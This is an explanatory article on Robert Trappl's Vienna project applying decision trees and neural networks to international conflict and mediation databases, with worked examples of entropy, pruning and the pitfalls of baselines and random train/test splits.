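# Robert Trappl's research on machine learning and international conflict databases

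## The Vienna project and its conflict databases

Robert Trappl is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who led a long-running project in Vienna on preventing and ending wars. From 1992 he and his colleagues at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) applied machine learning to conflict databases. A conflict database is a table of past conflicts, or of events within them, that records the same variables for each entry, such as the issue in dispute, the duration or the number of deaths. Machine learning programs derive rules from these entries instead of relying on rules written by a programmer. In *Machine Learning and Case-Based Reasoning* (1997), Trappl, Fürnkranz and colleagues described the aim as finding out what AI could contribute to "the avoidance and termination of crises and wars".

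### From the 1986 proposal to the databases

Trappl (2006), in *Programming for Peace*, recalled that defence agencies had funded AI since the 1950s in order to make "better warfare". He thought that AI researchers who honestly believe their field delivers results should also try it on the opposite problem. He wanted to help government decision-makers who hope to prevent or end a war, as well as concerned groups outside government. OFAI's project page, *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars*, adds the decision-makers' advisers and scholars of international relations, and describes the outside groups as people who oppose a government's course towards war and need solid arguments. An adviser in the middle of a crisis needs a recommendation for that one case, while a scholar may be content with a pattern that holds on average over fifty years.

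Trappl warned that "Programming for Peace" should not mean "peace at any price", and could even mean going to war to establish a lasting peace. His example was the American entry into the war against Hitler's Germany, which nearly all Europeans welcomed. This matters for the databases because a table that codes every ceasefire as a success does not record whether the ceasefire was just.

Trappl made his first proposal in 1986, during the Cold War, to make a "hot" war between the superpowers less likely. He suggested that American and Soviet scientists jointly develop an intercultural knowledge base, a program to translate between English and Russian, and an expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists, for handling crises. The proposal did not involve a conflict database. Other researchers were then writing programs about particular crises. UNCLESAM, a rule-based simulation,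 reproduced American decision-making over the Dominican Republic between 1961 and 1965. Dwain Mefford's program on Soviet responses to crises in Eastern Europe matched histories against past cases and assembled composite precedents from them. The Vienna group later took a similar approach with case-based reasoning, which handles a new case by retrieving the most similar past cases and adapting what worked in them.

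In 1991 Trappl and Silvia Miksch reviewed this research in a Prague conference paper, "Can Artificial Intelligence Contribute to Peacefare?", forming the word "peacefare" by analogy with "warfare". Trappl published another paper, on the role of AI in avoiding war, in 1992, the year OFAI gives for the start of the project. According to Trappl, the early work was more conceptual, and the later work drew increasingly on databases of conflicts, crises and attempts to manage them. The papers at an international workshop on the subject in Vienna in November 1993 included "Application of Machine Learning Methods to the KOSIMO Database". Several technical reports followed in 1994, and the paper "Digging for Peace" in 1996.

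The core staff was small. Johannes Fürnkranz was first author of the 1994 report on predicting the outcome of mediation by machine learning, and Johann Petrak wrote the group's case-based reasoning software, VIE-CBR. The data came from political scientists elsewhere. Frank Pfetsch and Peter Billing had compiled the German handbook of conflicts that accompanied the Heidelberg database KOSIMO. Jacob Bercovitch, a mediation scholar at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, directed the database that became Confman, and Philip Schrodt at the University of Kansas ran the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS). OFAI also lists John Mallery of MIT and Sigrid Unseld in Zürich as partners. Mallery had worked on turning political texts into networks of concepts that a computer can search, and Unseld wrote a 1993 overview with Trappl and Miksch. Georg Dorffner later joined for the work with neural networks.

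Austrian public bodies funded this work. Trappl names the Jubilee Fund of the Austrian National Bank and the federal science ministry, which had four names over the period. In 2000 the ministry invited proposals on "Promoting Peace and Preventing Violence". It received 22, and an international jury picked three, including the Vienna project. The grant supported two years of work, including the extension of Confman to the year 2000 and the workshop that led to *Programming for Peace*. In May 2021 OFAI, which Trappl then directed, announced an online lecture by him, also titled "Programming for Peace".

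### What one record holds

The three databases differ in what each row represents. A row in KOSIMO represents a conflict, a row in Bercovitch's data represents one attempt to settle a conflict, and a row in KEDS represents something one actor did to another on a given day.

KOSIMO is short for *Konflikt-Simulations-Modell*. According to Pfetsch's chapter in Trappl's volume, the first version contained 661 conflicts, which reduce to 287 basic conflicts between 1945 and 1995, with 28 descriptive variables. One variable is the contested item, for example territory, secession, national power or natural resources. Schwank, Trinn and Wencker (2013), in *Der Heidelberger Ansatz der Konfliktdatenerfassung*, note that nine of the ten categories now in use at Heidelberg date from the beginning. Another variable is intensity, which in Pfetsch's chapter runs from 1 (latent conflict) through 2 (crisis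 with little or no violence) and 3 (serious crisis) to 4 (war). The database was built mainly to capture the lower levels. Pfetsch and Rohloff (2000), in *KOSIMO*, argued that conflict research had focused on violence and on wars between states, and that a database that also included non-violent and domestic conflicts would support more accurate statements about trends. The non-violent cases are essential for Trappl's purpose, because learning how wars are avoided requires data on conflicts that did not become wars.

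Bercovitch's data go down to the level of the conflict management attempt, meaning one recorded effort to settle or contain a conflict, such as a round of mediation or negotiation. Bercovitch and Jackson (2001), in *Negotiation or Mediation?*, counted 295 international disputes between 1945 and 1995, with 1,858 mediation attempts and 1,154 negotiation attempts. The attempts are spread very unevenly. Seventy-five disputes had no formal conflict management at all, while the Yugoslav dispute alone accounts for 190 of the mediation attempts. The variables describe the dispute, the parties and the attempt itself. Here is an invented mediation record, simplified but with variables of the kind that the database holds:

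| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
| Parties | State A and State B |
| Main issue | Border territory (a tangible issue) |
| Fatalities | 1,001–5,000 |
| Power disparity between the parties | Medium |
| Internal fragmentation of the parties | Low |
| Timing | 14 months after the fighting began |
| Initiator | Both parties |
| Mediator | Envoy of a regional organisation |
| Place of the talks | Capital of a neutral country |
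| **Outcome** | **Ceasefire, counted as a success** |

A learning program receives many such rows and looks for combinations of the upper values that tend to go with one outcome or the other. Some entries summarize several measures. Power disparity, for instance, combines national product, national product per head, military spending, territory and population.

KEDS records contain far less detail and are far more numerous. *KEDS* (Schrodt, Davis and Weddle, 1994) describes a program that reads the opening sentences of Reuters news reports and reduces each to a date, a source (the actor who does something), an event code and a target (the actor to whom it is done). When a Jordanian official visits Syria, the program writes two records, one in which Jordan (JOR) visits Syria (SYR) under code 032 and one in which Syria receives Jordan under code 033. The codes come from an older scheme with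 63 categories, the World Events Interaction Survey. The Kansas group's Middle East series held about 60,000 events over twelve years. *Searching for patterns in political event sequences* (Kovar, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2000), from the Vienna group, used another part of the KEDS collection, which covers interactions between countries in the Persian Gulf region. KEDS records have no outcome column, so a researcher who wants to know whether a visit did any good has to look at what came after it.

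### How coders decide what counts

Bercovitch's coders included a dispute in the database if it met two criteria. It had to involve two states, although one of them could be involved indirectly through a civil conflict, and it had to include a significant use of force, which could be anything from threats and military build-ups to open warfare. The number of deaths did not matter. The coders worked from the *New York Times*, *The Times*, Keesing's archive of world events, Reuters and case histories.

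Heidelberg also declined to define conflict by a number of deaths, and its definition is broader. Under the current rules, which are stricter and more detailed than those of the 1990s, HIIK's *Methodology of the Heidelberg Conflict Research* requires a clash of positions between at least two assertive actors over something that matters to a whole society. The actors must also pursue it outside established procedures, in a way that threatens core functions of a state or the international order. Schwank and colleagues give the example of two states that contest a territorial claim entirely before the International Court of Justice, which does not count as a political conflict under this definition. Coding conflicts here also requires judgement. Where reliable casualty figures are missing, today's coders look for phrases such as "dozens of" or "scores of" in news reports, and if those are not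 enough, they rely on their own knowledge of the conflict.

A mediation attempt is harder to delimit than a conflict. In mediation, the disputants seek or accept help from an outsider who neither uses force nor imposes a binding ruling. Bercovitch and Jackson say this can range from formal debate at the United Nations to a conversation at an embassy cocktail party, and they describe mediation as a continuous process. The database still has to divide that process into separate attempts. It counts formal efforts, and talks that stayed secret are presumably missing because the coders relied on published sources. The KEDS project later adopted a more mechanical rule, described on its page *Event Data Sets*, which defines a mediation episode as one mediator meeting both parties within a week. This rule is easy to reproduce, but it would exclude a case where an envoy took ten days to travel between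 two capitals and meet both sides.

Schrodt, Gerner and colleagues (2001), in *Analyzing the dynamics of international mediation processes*, list several possible measures of success: whether the disputants openly agree to mediation, whether they reach a formal agreement, and whether violence falls afterwards. A common convention in mediation research counts a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full settlement as success and anything less as failure. Under that convention, the invented record above remains a success even if the shooting resumes a month later. A program trained on such labels therefore learns what tends to precede an agreement, which is not quite the same as what ends a war.

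Automatic coding removes the differences between coders but introduces its own errors. Schrodt and colleagues report that their program, which matched words by their first letters, once mistook an American's surname, Beaty, for the verb "beat". Human coding is also error-prone. Schrodt and Yonamine put its sustained accuracy at about 70% at best, and mention that one well-known human-coded collection left out the Korean War.

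### Training data, test data and baseline accuracy

A program with enough variables to choose from can fit almost any set of past cases. In the extreme, it memorises them. If an attempt with 14 months of fighting, a regional envoy and a neutral capital succeeded, it predicts that every attempt with exactly those features will succeed. Researchers therefore divide the records into training data, from which the program derives its rules, and test data, which they hold back to check those rules. Only the score on the test data indicates how the rules would do in a new crisis. Clayton and Gleditsch (2014), in *Will We See Helping Hands?*, make the case for such tests in the study of conflict management. They also give a reason to expect modest scores, which is that the outcome of mediation depends heavily on private information and other things outside observers cannot see.

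A program's accuracy means little without the baseline accuracy, which is the share of cases that always predicting the most common outcome would get right. If 60 of 100 mediation attempts fail, someone who knows nothing about them can be right 60% of the time by always predicting failure. A program that gets 64% right on the same cases is only four percentage points better. Always predicting failure is still useless to a mediator, because it never identifies an attempt that is likely to succeed.

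Even a well-established pattern may improve predictions only slightly. Bercovitch and Jackson studied whether disputants used mediation or direct negotiation, though not whether the attempts succeeded. Of their 3,012 attempts, 61.7% were mediation, so always guessing "mediation" would be right that often. They found that the choice was strongly linked to the type of issue. Negotiation was more common for tangible issues such as territory or resources, and mediation for intangible ones such as ideology or ethnic identity. A link this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Guessing "negotiation" for every tangible issue and "mediation" for every intangible one would be right for 1,971 attempts, or 65.4%, a gain of less than four percentage points. Even that gain was measured on the same records that suggested the rule, not on separate test data.

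Mediation attempts are spread unevenly across disputes, which makes a fair test harder. About one in ten of the mediation records comes from the Yugoslav dispute, and those records share the same parties and much of the same background. If a researcher splits the records at random into training and test data, Yugoslav attempts appear in both, and the program can do well on the test partly because it was trained on the same war. An adviser facing a new war has no such advantage. To imitate the adviser's position, the researcher would have to keep all the attempts from any one dispute in the same set.

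## Learning from mediation records with decision trees

A decision tree is a sequence of questions, learned from past cases, that leads to a predicted outcome. For mediation attempts, the tree might first split cases by the length of the fighting, then split long wars by power disparity and short ones by type of mediator, with every branch ending in "success" or "failure". An adviser can follow the path to a prediction and object to any step in it, which is hard to do with a formula of many weighted terms. The Vienna group grew its trees with C4.5, a program the computer scientist Ross Quinlan published in 1993. Trappl hoped such trees would show which way of handling a new crisis was most likely to succeed.

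### How C4.5 grows and prunes a tree

C4.5 is the successor to ID3, which Quinlan developed while working on chess endgames. Schrodt (2004), in *Patterns, Rules and Learning*, calls ID3 "in a sense" the linear regression of machine learning, meaning the sturdy standard method on which others build. Both programs start with all the training cases in one group. They try every variable, choose the one that best separates the outcomes, and divide the cases by its values. They then repeat this within each new group, where a different variable may be best. For a numerical variable, such as months of fighting, C4.5 tries a series of cut-off points. A branch ends when all its cases have the same outcome or when no useful variable remains.

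The programs measure separation by entropy, which expresses in bits how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the attempts in a group succeeded, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when half the attempts succeeded and 0 when all or none did. The information gain of a variable is the entropy before the attempts are split on that variable minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by their size.

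Suppose a database holds 100 mediation attempts, of which 40 succeeded. Its entropy is 0.97 bits. In 50 attempts the mediator proposed terms for a settlement, and 30 of these succeeded. In the other 50 the mediator only carried messages between the parties, and 10 succeeded. The attempts with proposals still have an entropy of 0.97 bits, because 30 successes and 20 failures are as mixed as 40 and 60. The message-only attempts have an entropy of 0.72 bits. The average is 0.85 bits, so splitting on the mediator's role yields a gain of about 0.12 bits. A tree with this single question predicts success where the mediator proposed terms and failure otherwise. It gets 30 + 40 = 70 of the 100 cases right, compared with a baseline accuracy of 60%.

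Information gain is biased towards variables with many values. If each of the 100 attempts had a different mediator, the mediator's name would divide the records into 100 groups of one and gain the full 0.97 bits, although it would be useless for any new mediator. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is 1 bit for two equal groups and 6.6 bits for 100 groups of one. The name then scores 0.15, still slightly more than the 0.12 for the mediator's role. C4.5 nevertheless excludes the name because, by default, it requires at least two branches of a split to contain two or more cases each.

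Schrodt points out that with many variables ID3 usually classifies every training case correctly, and fails only when two cases agree on all variables but differ in outcome. Many branches of such a tree end in a single case, so C4.5 prunes the tree. It works upwards from the ends of the branches, comparing each subtree with a single prediction for the same cases and estimating how many errors each would make on new data. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, especially for branches with few cases.

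Suppose a tree has split 14 mediation attempts by type of mediator into branches of five failures, eight failures and one success. The split makes no errors on the training data, whereas predicting failure for all 14 makes one. For new data, however, C4.5 estimates about 3.2 errors with the split and about 2.5 without it. The branch with one success adds 0.75 to the first estimate because a single case is very little evidence. C4.5 therefore removes the split and predicts failure for all 14.

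Conflict databases have many missing values, which the two programs handle differently. Schrodt's version of ID3 treats "missing" as one more value, which can be informative. His example is infant mortality figures, which tend to be missing for poor rural areas where mortality is high. A missing death toll might similarly indicate a war that reporters could not reach. C4.5 instead splits a case with a missing value among all the branches, in proportion to the number of cases with known values in each.

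The 70% in the example is accuracy on the records used to derive the rule, and accuracy on test data would probably be lower. C4.5 chose the mediator's role because it best separated successes from failures in these records, which may be partly luck. If the true success rates were 55% and 25% instead of 60% and 20%, the rule would be right only 65% of the time. Luck alone would hardly produce a gain of 0.12 bits among 100 unrelated attempts, even after a search through several dozen variables, but attempts from the same war are related. Further down the tree, the groups shrink to ten or twenty cases, and with so many variables to try, some chance pattern will nearly always turn up.

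### The Vienna experiments from 1993 to 1997

The group started by studying whole conflicts in its 1993 workshop paper, *Application of Machine Learning Methods to the KOSIMO Database*. OFAI also lists a 1994 report in which Robert Kopecny used C4.5 to study how conflicts in the Alker database developed.

The 1994 report *Machine Learning Methods for International Conflict Databases*, by Fürnkranz, Petrak, Trappl and Bercovitch, was a case study in predicting the outcome of mediation. Decision trees are better suited to this problem than to predicting the course of a whole war. KOSIMO has a few hundred basic conflicts, many of which lasted for years and ended for a mixture of reasons. Bercovitch's data have far more rows, each about a shorter event, and similar mediation attempts recur. The data also include factors that people can decide, such as who mediates and where the talks take place.

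Trappl, Fürnkranz and Petrak (1996) presented *Digging for Peace* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Budapest. According to its subtitle, the paper uses machine learning for "assessing" international conflict databases. The word fits because a tree's score is partly a test of the data. If a good learning program cannot beat the baseline, the variables that the coders recorded may contain little information about the outcome.

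Two longer papers followed in 1997. Fürnkranz, Petrak and Trappl published "Knowledge Discovery in International Conflict Databases" in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* and wrote a book chapter with Bercovitch that also covered case-based reasoning. The chapter cites two works relevant to the problems above. In one, George John, Ron Kohavi and Karl Pfleger discuss irrelevant variables and how to choose a useful subset before growing a tree. In the other, Igor Kononenko and Ivan Bratko propose a stricter measure than accuracy. It scores a program by the information its forecasts add to the overall frequencies, so a program that gave every attempt in the example a 40% chance of success would score zero.

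OFAI's project page does not give accuracy figures or the leading variables for these early trees. It reports that the earlier research had shown Bercovitch's database to be the most comprehensive of its kind in the world. The group based its later work on this database.

### Results from comparable studies

Schrodt had already grown decision trees for a closely related problem, the outcomes of conflicts between states. He used Robert Butterworth's records of 310 interstate conflicts between 1945 and 1974, with 47 variables on the conflict, the efforts to manage it and the result. He grew a tree on a random half of the cases and tested it on the other half. He repeated this between 50 and 200 times with new random splits, because chance can make the accuracy from a single split too high or too low. He also counted which variables the trees used most often and grew simpler trees from those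 alone.

Schrodt reported the results in *Classification of Interstate Conflict Outcomes Using a Bootstrapped CLS Algorithm*. CLS is the older procedure at the core of ID3. Trees using five or fewer variables did almost as well as trees using the original 38. When he fitted these smaller trees to the whole database, they classified 95–100% of the cases correctly, but their accuracy on held-out cases averaged 50–60%.

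Five variables can fit 310 conflicts almost perfectly because they allow so many combinations. If each had six categories, there would be 7,776 possible combinations, about 25 for every conflict, so the tree could give nearly every conflict its own branch. The test results are therefore the ones that matter, and they look poor compared with the baseline. Schrodt says the most common outcome accounts for about 55–75% of the cases in Butterworth's data. On those ranges, the trees did no better on the whole than always predicting the most common outcome, and may well have done worse. Even their 50–60% accuracy may be slightly inflated, since Schrodt chose the few variables using the complete database, including cases on which he later tested the trees.

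This also affects how to interpret the reduction from 38 variables to five. The five may contain nearly everything important about how conflicts end, but it may equally be that none of the 38 helps much with a new conflict, so leaving most of them out does no harm. However, Schrodt was also interested in small trees because he regarded them as plausible models of how people generalise from past cases, and a tree need not forecast well for that purpose.

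Wickboldt, Bercovitch and Piramuthu (1999), in *Dynamics of International Mediation*, returned to mediation. They combined decision trees with feature selection (choosing a subset of the variables), which the 1997 chapter had also considered, to find out which variables influence success and how they are related. Their results confirmed some earlier findings and, in their view, added new insights into the most important factors. The agreement is reassuring, but less so when a tree and an earlier statistical study use the same records, because any peculiarity in the coding will affect both.

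Druckman, Harris and Fürnkranz (2006), in *Modeling International Negotiation*, had far fewer cases. They coded 42 international negotiations on 16 features and sorted them into five categories of negotiating objective, an average of about eight per category. They compared correlations with decision trees and with rule learning, a related method that produces separate if-then rules. After two or three divisions, a tree's groups would contain five or ten negotiations each.

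With so few cases, even a good estimate of accuracy is rough. If a tree classified 60% of 42 new negotiations correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anything from about 45% to 75%. It is also unsafe to trust a feature because it stands out. If all 16 features were irrelevant and independent of each other, and each had a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there would be a 56% chance that at least one did. In a small sample, an accidental pattern also has to be strong to look significant, so it will seem impressive. Druckman and colleagues concluded that statistics and machine learning together give a fuller picture of negotiations than either alone. That is reasonable, but the sample is no larger when both methods are applied to the same 42 cases.

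### From prediction to advice

According to OFAI's project page, decision trees show how much each variable influences success and can therefore guide decision-makers towards more successful actions. This inference is weak because a branch of a tree describes which factors and outcomes occurred together in past attempts. Advice requires knowing what would have happened in the same dispute if the mediator had acted differently.

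This matters more because mediators don't enter conflicts or choose strategies at random. Mediation tends to go to the harder disputes, which are long, intense and complex and have unequal or internally divided parties. Clayton and Gleditsch could predict relatively well which civil wars would see mediation, even for cases they had not used to build the model, which would not have been possible if mediation occurred at random. They were notably less successful at predicting its outcome. The strategy also depends on the situation. An envoy who finds two exhausted armies may draft a settlement, whereas one whose hosts still expect to win may only carry messages.

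The invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that 60 of the 100 disputes had reached a stalemate, in which neither side expected to gain from further fighting, and that the attempts were distributed like this:

| | Mediator proposed terms | Mediator only carried messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate | 30 of 50 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |
| No stalemate | No attempts | 4 of 40 succeeded |
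| **All attempts** | **30 of 50 succeeded** | **10 of 50 succeeded** |

In a stalemate, 60% of the attempts succeeded whichever role the mediator took. The division that C4.5 found, shown in the bottom row, seems to favour proposing terms because mediators did so only when the parties were ready to settle. An adviser who recommended proposing terms in a war without a stalemate would be recommending something that no mediator in the database had tried.

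If the coders had recorded stalemates, C4.5 would have split on that variable first, with a gain of 0.20 bits, and the mediator's role would then have added no information. Recording more variables can therefore help, and pruning cannot make up for a missing one. But readiness to settle is often part of the private information that Clayton and Gleditsch warn about, and the mediation itself can change that readiness.

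Even a perfect set of mediation records would not show what happens when nobody mediates, which a government needs to know for comparison. Schrodt illustrates the general problem with an example about crows. Given only black crows, most learning programs will infer that all objects are black or that all objects are crows. To learn that all crows are black, they also need examples of both black and white chickens. Similarly, a decision tree trained only on mediation attempts can distinguish promising ones from unpromising ones, but it cannot show that mediating is better than leaving the parties to negotiate by themselves.

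Another practical limit is that some variables in a historical record are final totals, such as the number of deaths in the whole dispute, which nobody knows while the dispute continues. Clayton and Gleditsch used the war in Syria to argue that one can assess the information in their model beforehand. Any tree meant for advisers should also rely only on information that can be assessed beforehand. It should separate what a mediator can choose, such as the place of the talks, from what the mediator has to accept, such as the power disparity between the parties.

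Prediction can still be useful without an explanation of causes. An aid agency that wants to know whether a ceasefire is likely next month needs only a forecast that beats the baseline on new cases, though Schrodt's results show that this is hard to achieve.

### Trees as a source of hypotheses

The stronger argument for these trees is that they suggest things to investigate. A tree can find that a variable matters only under certain conditions, for example that the mediator's rank makes a difference only in long wars. With a standard regression, a researcher normally has to think of such a combination and add it to the equation, whereas C4.5 tries many that nobody has thought of. Most of the patterns it finds will be coincidences, but checking a few against case histories or newer data takes little work.

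John Mallery's work at MIT was also openly exploratory. *Beyond Correlation* (Mallery 1994) describes software for SHERFACS, another database on the management of international conflicts. A researcher could select a group of cases, such as crises in which the United States and the Soviet Union were the main parties, and have a decision-tree program derive if-then rules for them. The researcher could also filter the cases by hand, compare the order of events and read a written summary of a crisis, so anyone who doubted a rule could check the cases behind it.

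More recent work with mediators also uses machine learning in a supporting role. *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* (2022) describes tools that organise the complex data of a mediation process and show where political actors are converging or diverging. The possible benefits it lists include drawing attention to overlooked areas of conflict and challenging prejudices that have built up during the process. A mediator can check such suggestions against the documents or with the parties, without having to assume that what succeeded in the past will succeed again.

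In the invented example, a scholar who saw the tree's first split might suspect that mediators succeed by proposing terms. The next step would be to read about the ten successes in which the mediator only carried messages. Six of these followed a stalemate, which would give the scholar a better hypothesis than the first one.

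## Predicting conflict management outcomes before and after the Cold War

The data for the Vienna group's early decision trees ended in 1995, so they covered little of the period after the Cold War. With the Austrian ministry's grant, the group extended Bercovitch's Confman database to 2000. According to OFAI, the enlarged version contains 333 conflicts and 5,066 conflict management attempts, with 218 independent variables (possible predictors of the outcome) for each attempt.

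For the years up to 1995, Bercovitch and Jackson counted 295 conflicts and 3,012 attempts at mediation or negotiation. The enlarged database has only 38 more conflicts but over 2,000 more attempts. Some of the increase may come from other kinds of conflict management, such as arbitration, which their count left out. The rest may be because diplomats made unusually many attempts in the late 1990s, or because coders could find more of the attempts that were made.

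### How a multilayer perceptron classifies a case

Georg Dorffner and his colleagues tried two kinds of neural network on these data. The first, the multilayer perceptron, turns the description of a case into a probability. The researcher first converts the entries into numbers, for example 1 for a long war and 0 for a short one. Each of several "hidden units" then multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. An output unit does the same with the values of the hidden units:

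h_j = σ(a_j + Σ w_ji x_i)

p = σ(b + Σ v_j h_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here the x_i are the variables, the h_j are the hidden units and p is the predicted probability of success. The weights start out random. For each training case, the program compares p with the actual outcome and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the training data many times.

Without the hidden units, this is logistic regression, a linear classifier, in which a variable always pushes the prediction in the same direction. Hidden units allow the effect of one variable to depend on another. Suppose senior mediators succeeded only in long wars and junior ones only in short wars. No linear classifier could get all four combinations right, but a network with two hidden units could:

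| War | Mediator | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Senior | Near 1 | Near 0 | Success |
| Short | Junior | Near 0 | Near 1 | Success |
| Long | Junior | Near 0 | Near 0 | Failure |
| Short | Senior | Near 0 | Near 0 | Failure |

On the 1945–1995 data, OFAI reports "only minor differences" between the networks and linear classifiers. Perhaps few combinations of inputs affect how mediation and negotiation turn out, or they may matter but the data are too sparse to reveal them. A network with 218 inputs and ten hidden units has 2,201 weights and constants to estimate, compared with 219 for a linear classifier, and the extra ones can easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

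OFAI also reports that classification was significantly above chance but doesn't give the accuracy, which could still have been low. On 2,000 unrelated test cases, 53% accuracy would be significantly better than tossing a coin but could still fall below the baseline.

### Why a neural network did better at predicting conflict

Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, obtained a clearer gain from a neural network, but on a different task. They predicted whether a pair of states would come into conflict in a given year. As far as they knew, no previous statistical model using annual data had correctly given a conflict a probability above 50%. Their network detected about 17% of the conflicts in data held back for testing. This figure covers only actual conflicts, so it isn't comparable with the accuracy of a program that sorts mediation attempts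 into successes and failures.

They explain the gain by arguing that the causes of conflict have large effects only where conflict is already fairly likely. The risk of war between Swaziland and Saint Lucia would hardly change if either became slightly less democratic, but the risk between Iran and Iraq might fall dramatically if they became slightly more democratic. Standard models largely average over such pairs, whereas a neural network can learn that the same change matters only for some of them.

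Every dispute in Confman has already involved a significant use of force, so the database has no safe pairs like Swaziland and Saint Lucia. It therefore mostly lacks the contrast between safe and dangerous pairs that Beck and colleagues' network could use. This may be why Dorffner's networks gained so little, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation. The two results are compatible either way.

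### How a self-organizing map groups similar cases

Dorffner's team used the second kind of network, the self-organizing map, to explore the data. The map arranges cases on a grid so that similar ones lie close together. Each cell has a profile, a set of values for all the variables. The program takes one case at a time, finds the cell with the most similar profile, and moves that profile part of the way towards the case. It also moves the profiles of neighbouring cells, but less.

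Suppose the closest cell has a duration of 10 months and the new case has lasted 20. If the program moves the cell's profile a fifth of the way towards the new case, its duration becomes 12 months. A neighbouring cell at 8 months might move a tenth of the way, to 9.2. As training continues, the steps become smaller and affect fewer neighbours, until each area of the grid represents a type of case. A researcher who leaves the outcomes out of the training can mark the successes on the finished map and see whether they cluster in particular areas.

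OFAI says that the maps showed "interesting clusters and substructure in the data". Some structure was almost bound to appear, because attempts to settle the same war share the same main parties and often the same issue and power disparity. The program will therefore tend to place them together whether or not the diplomacy was similar. A cluster is more informative if it includes attempts from many different wars, which could be checked simply by counting the conflicts in each cluster.

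### Repeated attempts within one conflict

The Yugoslav dispute is an extreme case of a wider problem with random splits, since the enlarged Confman averages about 15 attempts per conflict. If a researcher randomly divided the attempts into equal training and test sets, all the attempts from a conflict with 15 would land in the same set in only about one of every 16,000 splits.

With 218 variables, a program can recognise a war from details such as the parties' populations and territory, even without their names. Suppose that 80% of the attempts succeed in half of the wars and only 20% succeed in the other half. A program that has learned only to recognise each war and predict its usual outcome will be right 80% of the time on a random test, but would do no better than chance on a new war.

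Neither OFAI's project summary nor Trappl's introduction to *Programming for Peace* states how the team divided attempts from the same conflict between training and test data. If it divided them at random, the above-chance result applies to further attempts in wars already in the database, and could be much weaker for a new war. An adviser may well want to predict the next attempt in a continuing war, and could reasonably train the program on earlier attempts from that war. But a random split also trains it on later attempts, which would not yet have happened.

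The results are also less certain because many of the attempts involve the same conflicts. If each conflict had 15 attempts, and outcomes within a conflict had a correlation of 0.3, the 5,066 attempts would carry about as much information as 970 independent ones. The margin of error for an accuracy of 60% would then grow from about 1.3 to about 3 percentage points.

### Why outcomes after 1989 seemed more predictable

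The team used the extended data to compare 1945–1989 with 1990–2000, with the fall of the Berlin Wall as the dividing line. Both the multilayer perceptron and the decision trees predicted outcomes better in the later period. Trappl adds that separating the periods produced a more accurate tree than the one for all years. OFAI and Trappl do not report the size of these differences or name the leading variables in either tree.

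Changes in world politics could explain the difference. During the Cold War, a superpower could keep a local war going, or press its ally to stop, for reasons that had little to do with the dispute. Once that influence receded, outcomes may have depended more on factors that Confman records, such as the issue in dispute and the balance of power between the parties. Negotiated settlements have also become the main way of ending conflicts since 1989, according to the book chapter *Peace Agreements* (2019).

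More settlements change the baseline accuracy, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. This can make a program look better or worse even if outcomes are no easier to predict. Suppose a program is right 60% of the time in a period when half the attempts fail, and 68% of the time in a period when 65% fail. Its accuracy has risen, but its lead over the baseline has shrunk from ten percentage points to three. Comparing the two periods therefore requires the baseline for each.

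The mix of cases also changed. The Yugoslav wars began in 1991 and drew many mediation attempts, which make up a much larger share of the later period than of the whole database. If the team split attempts at random into training and test sets, a few heavily mediated wars would make the 1990s look more predictable simply because the program had more chances to recognise them.

Coding is another possible cause. The Vienna project added the final years in a separate effort, and all of those records fall in the later period. If the new coders had fuller sources or applied the categories more uniformly, prediction would improve even if the conflicts themselves had not changed. Researchers could check this by comparing predictions for 1990–1995 with those for 1996–2000. An improvement that began only in 1996 would suggest that coding was the cause, since the Cold War was over in both periods.

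The mix of cases seems the most worrying of these explanations because it would produce the reported pattern in both the perceptron and the trees, so their agreement does little to rule it out. The important test is whether the difference remains when all the attempts from a conflict are kept together and the Yugoslav dispute is left out.

### Applying a tree to another period or region

OFAI describes the trees for the two periods as "significantly different", but trees can look different for trivial reasons. When two variables separate the outcomes almost equally well, a few extra cases can decide which one C4.5 puts at the top, and that choice changes every question below it. A more direct test would apply the 1945–1989 tree to conflict management attempts from the 1990s. If it predicted their outcomes much less accurately than a tree trained on other conflicts of the 1990s, the patterns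 would have changed.

A decision tree can go out of date in several ways. A tree learned from Cold War cases might first split conflicts by whether the superpowers support opposite sides. After the Soviet Union dissolved, almost every case would follow the same branch, so the split would no longer help distinguish between them. A split can also remain useful while the outcomes linked to its branches change. If regional organisations become better at mediating, a branch that used to contain mostly failures may come to contain mostly successes, but the tree will still predict failure.

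The group also built separate trees for different world regions. OFAI suggests that these give decision-makers hints about which conditions favour success in each region. Trappl reports that some of them had a higher predictive value than the overall tree. Some would probably score higher even if region made no difference, because accuracy varies by chance between groups of cases. Dividing the data also leaves fewer conflicts for each tree, so one long war can dominate a region's data. To show that regional trees help, the team would have to compare all of them, including the less accurate ones, with the overall tree on the same new conflicts.

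An adviser in 2001 would have had to choose between a tree based on a few recent conflicts and one based on many conflicts from a different era. Testing on later years, now common practice in conflict forecasting, is the best way to find out which works better. Mittermaier (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, describes how forecasters hold back a small part of the data, such as the last available year, as a known "future".

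### Later tests on civil wars

Clayton and Gleditsch tested whether a statistical model fitted to civil wars from 1946–1992 could predict mediation and its success in 1993–2003. Each record in their data covers one conflict in one calendar year. The model has eight predictors, including the rebels' strength relative to the government, whether the war is about territory, and whether mediation took place in the previous year. It first estimates whether mediation will occur and then whether it will succeed, meaning that it leads to at least an agreement on how to proceed.

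The model correctly predicted whether mediation occurred in 84% of the later records, a substantial gain over the roughly 73% achieved by always predicting "no mediation". It also correctly predicted whether there was successful mediation in 84%, but this is much less impressive because always predicting "no success" would have been right in 85%. Successful mediation is rare because in most years there is no mediation at all.

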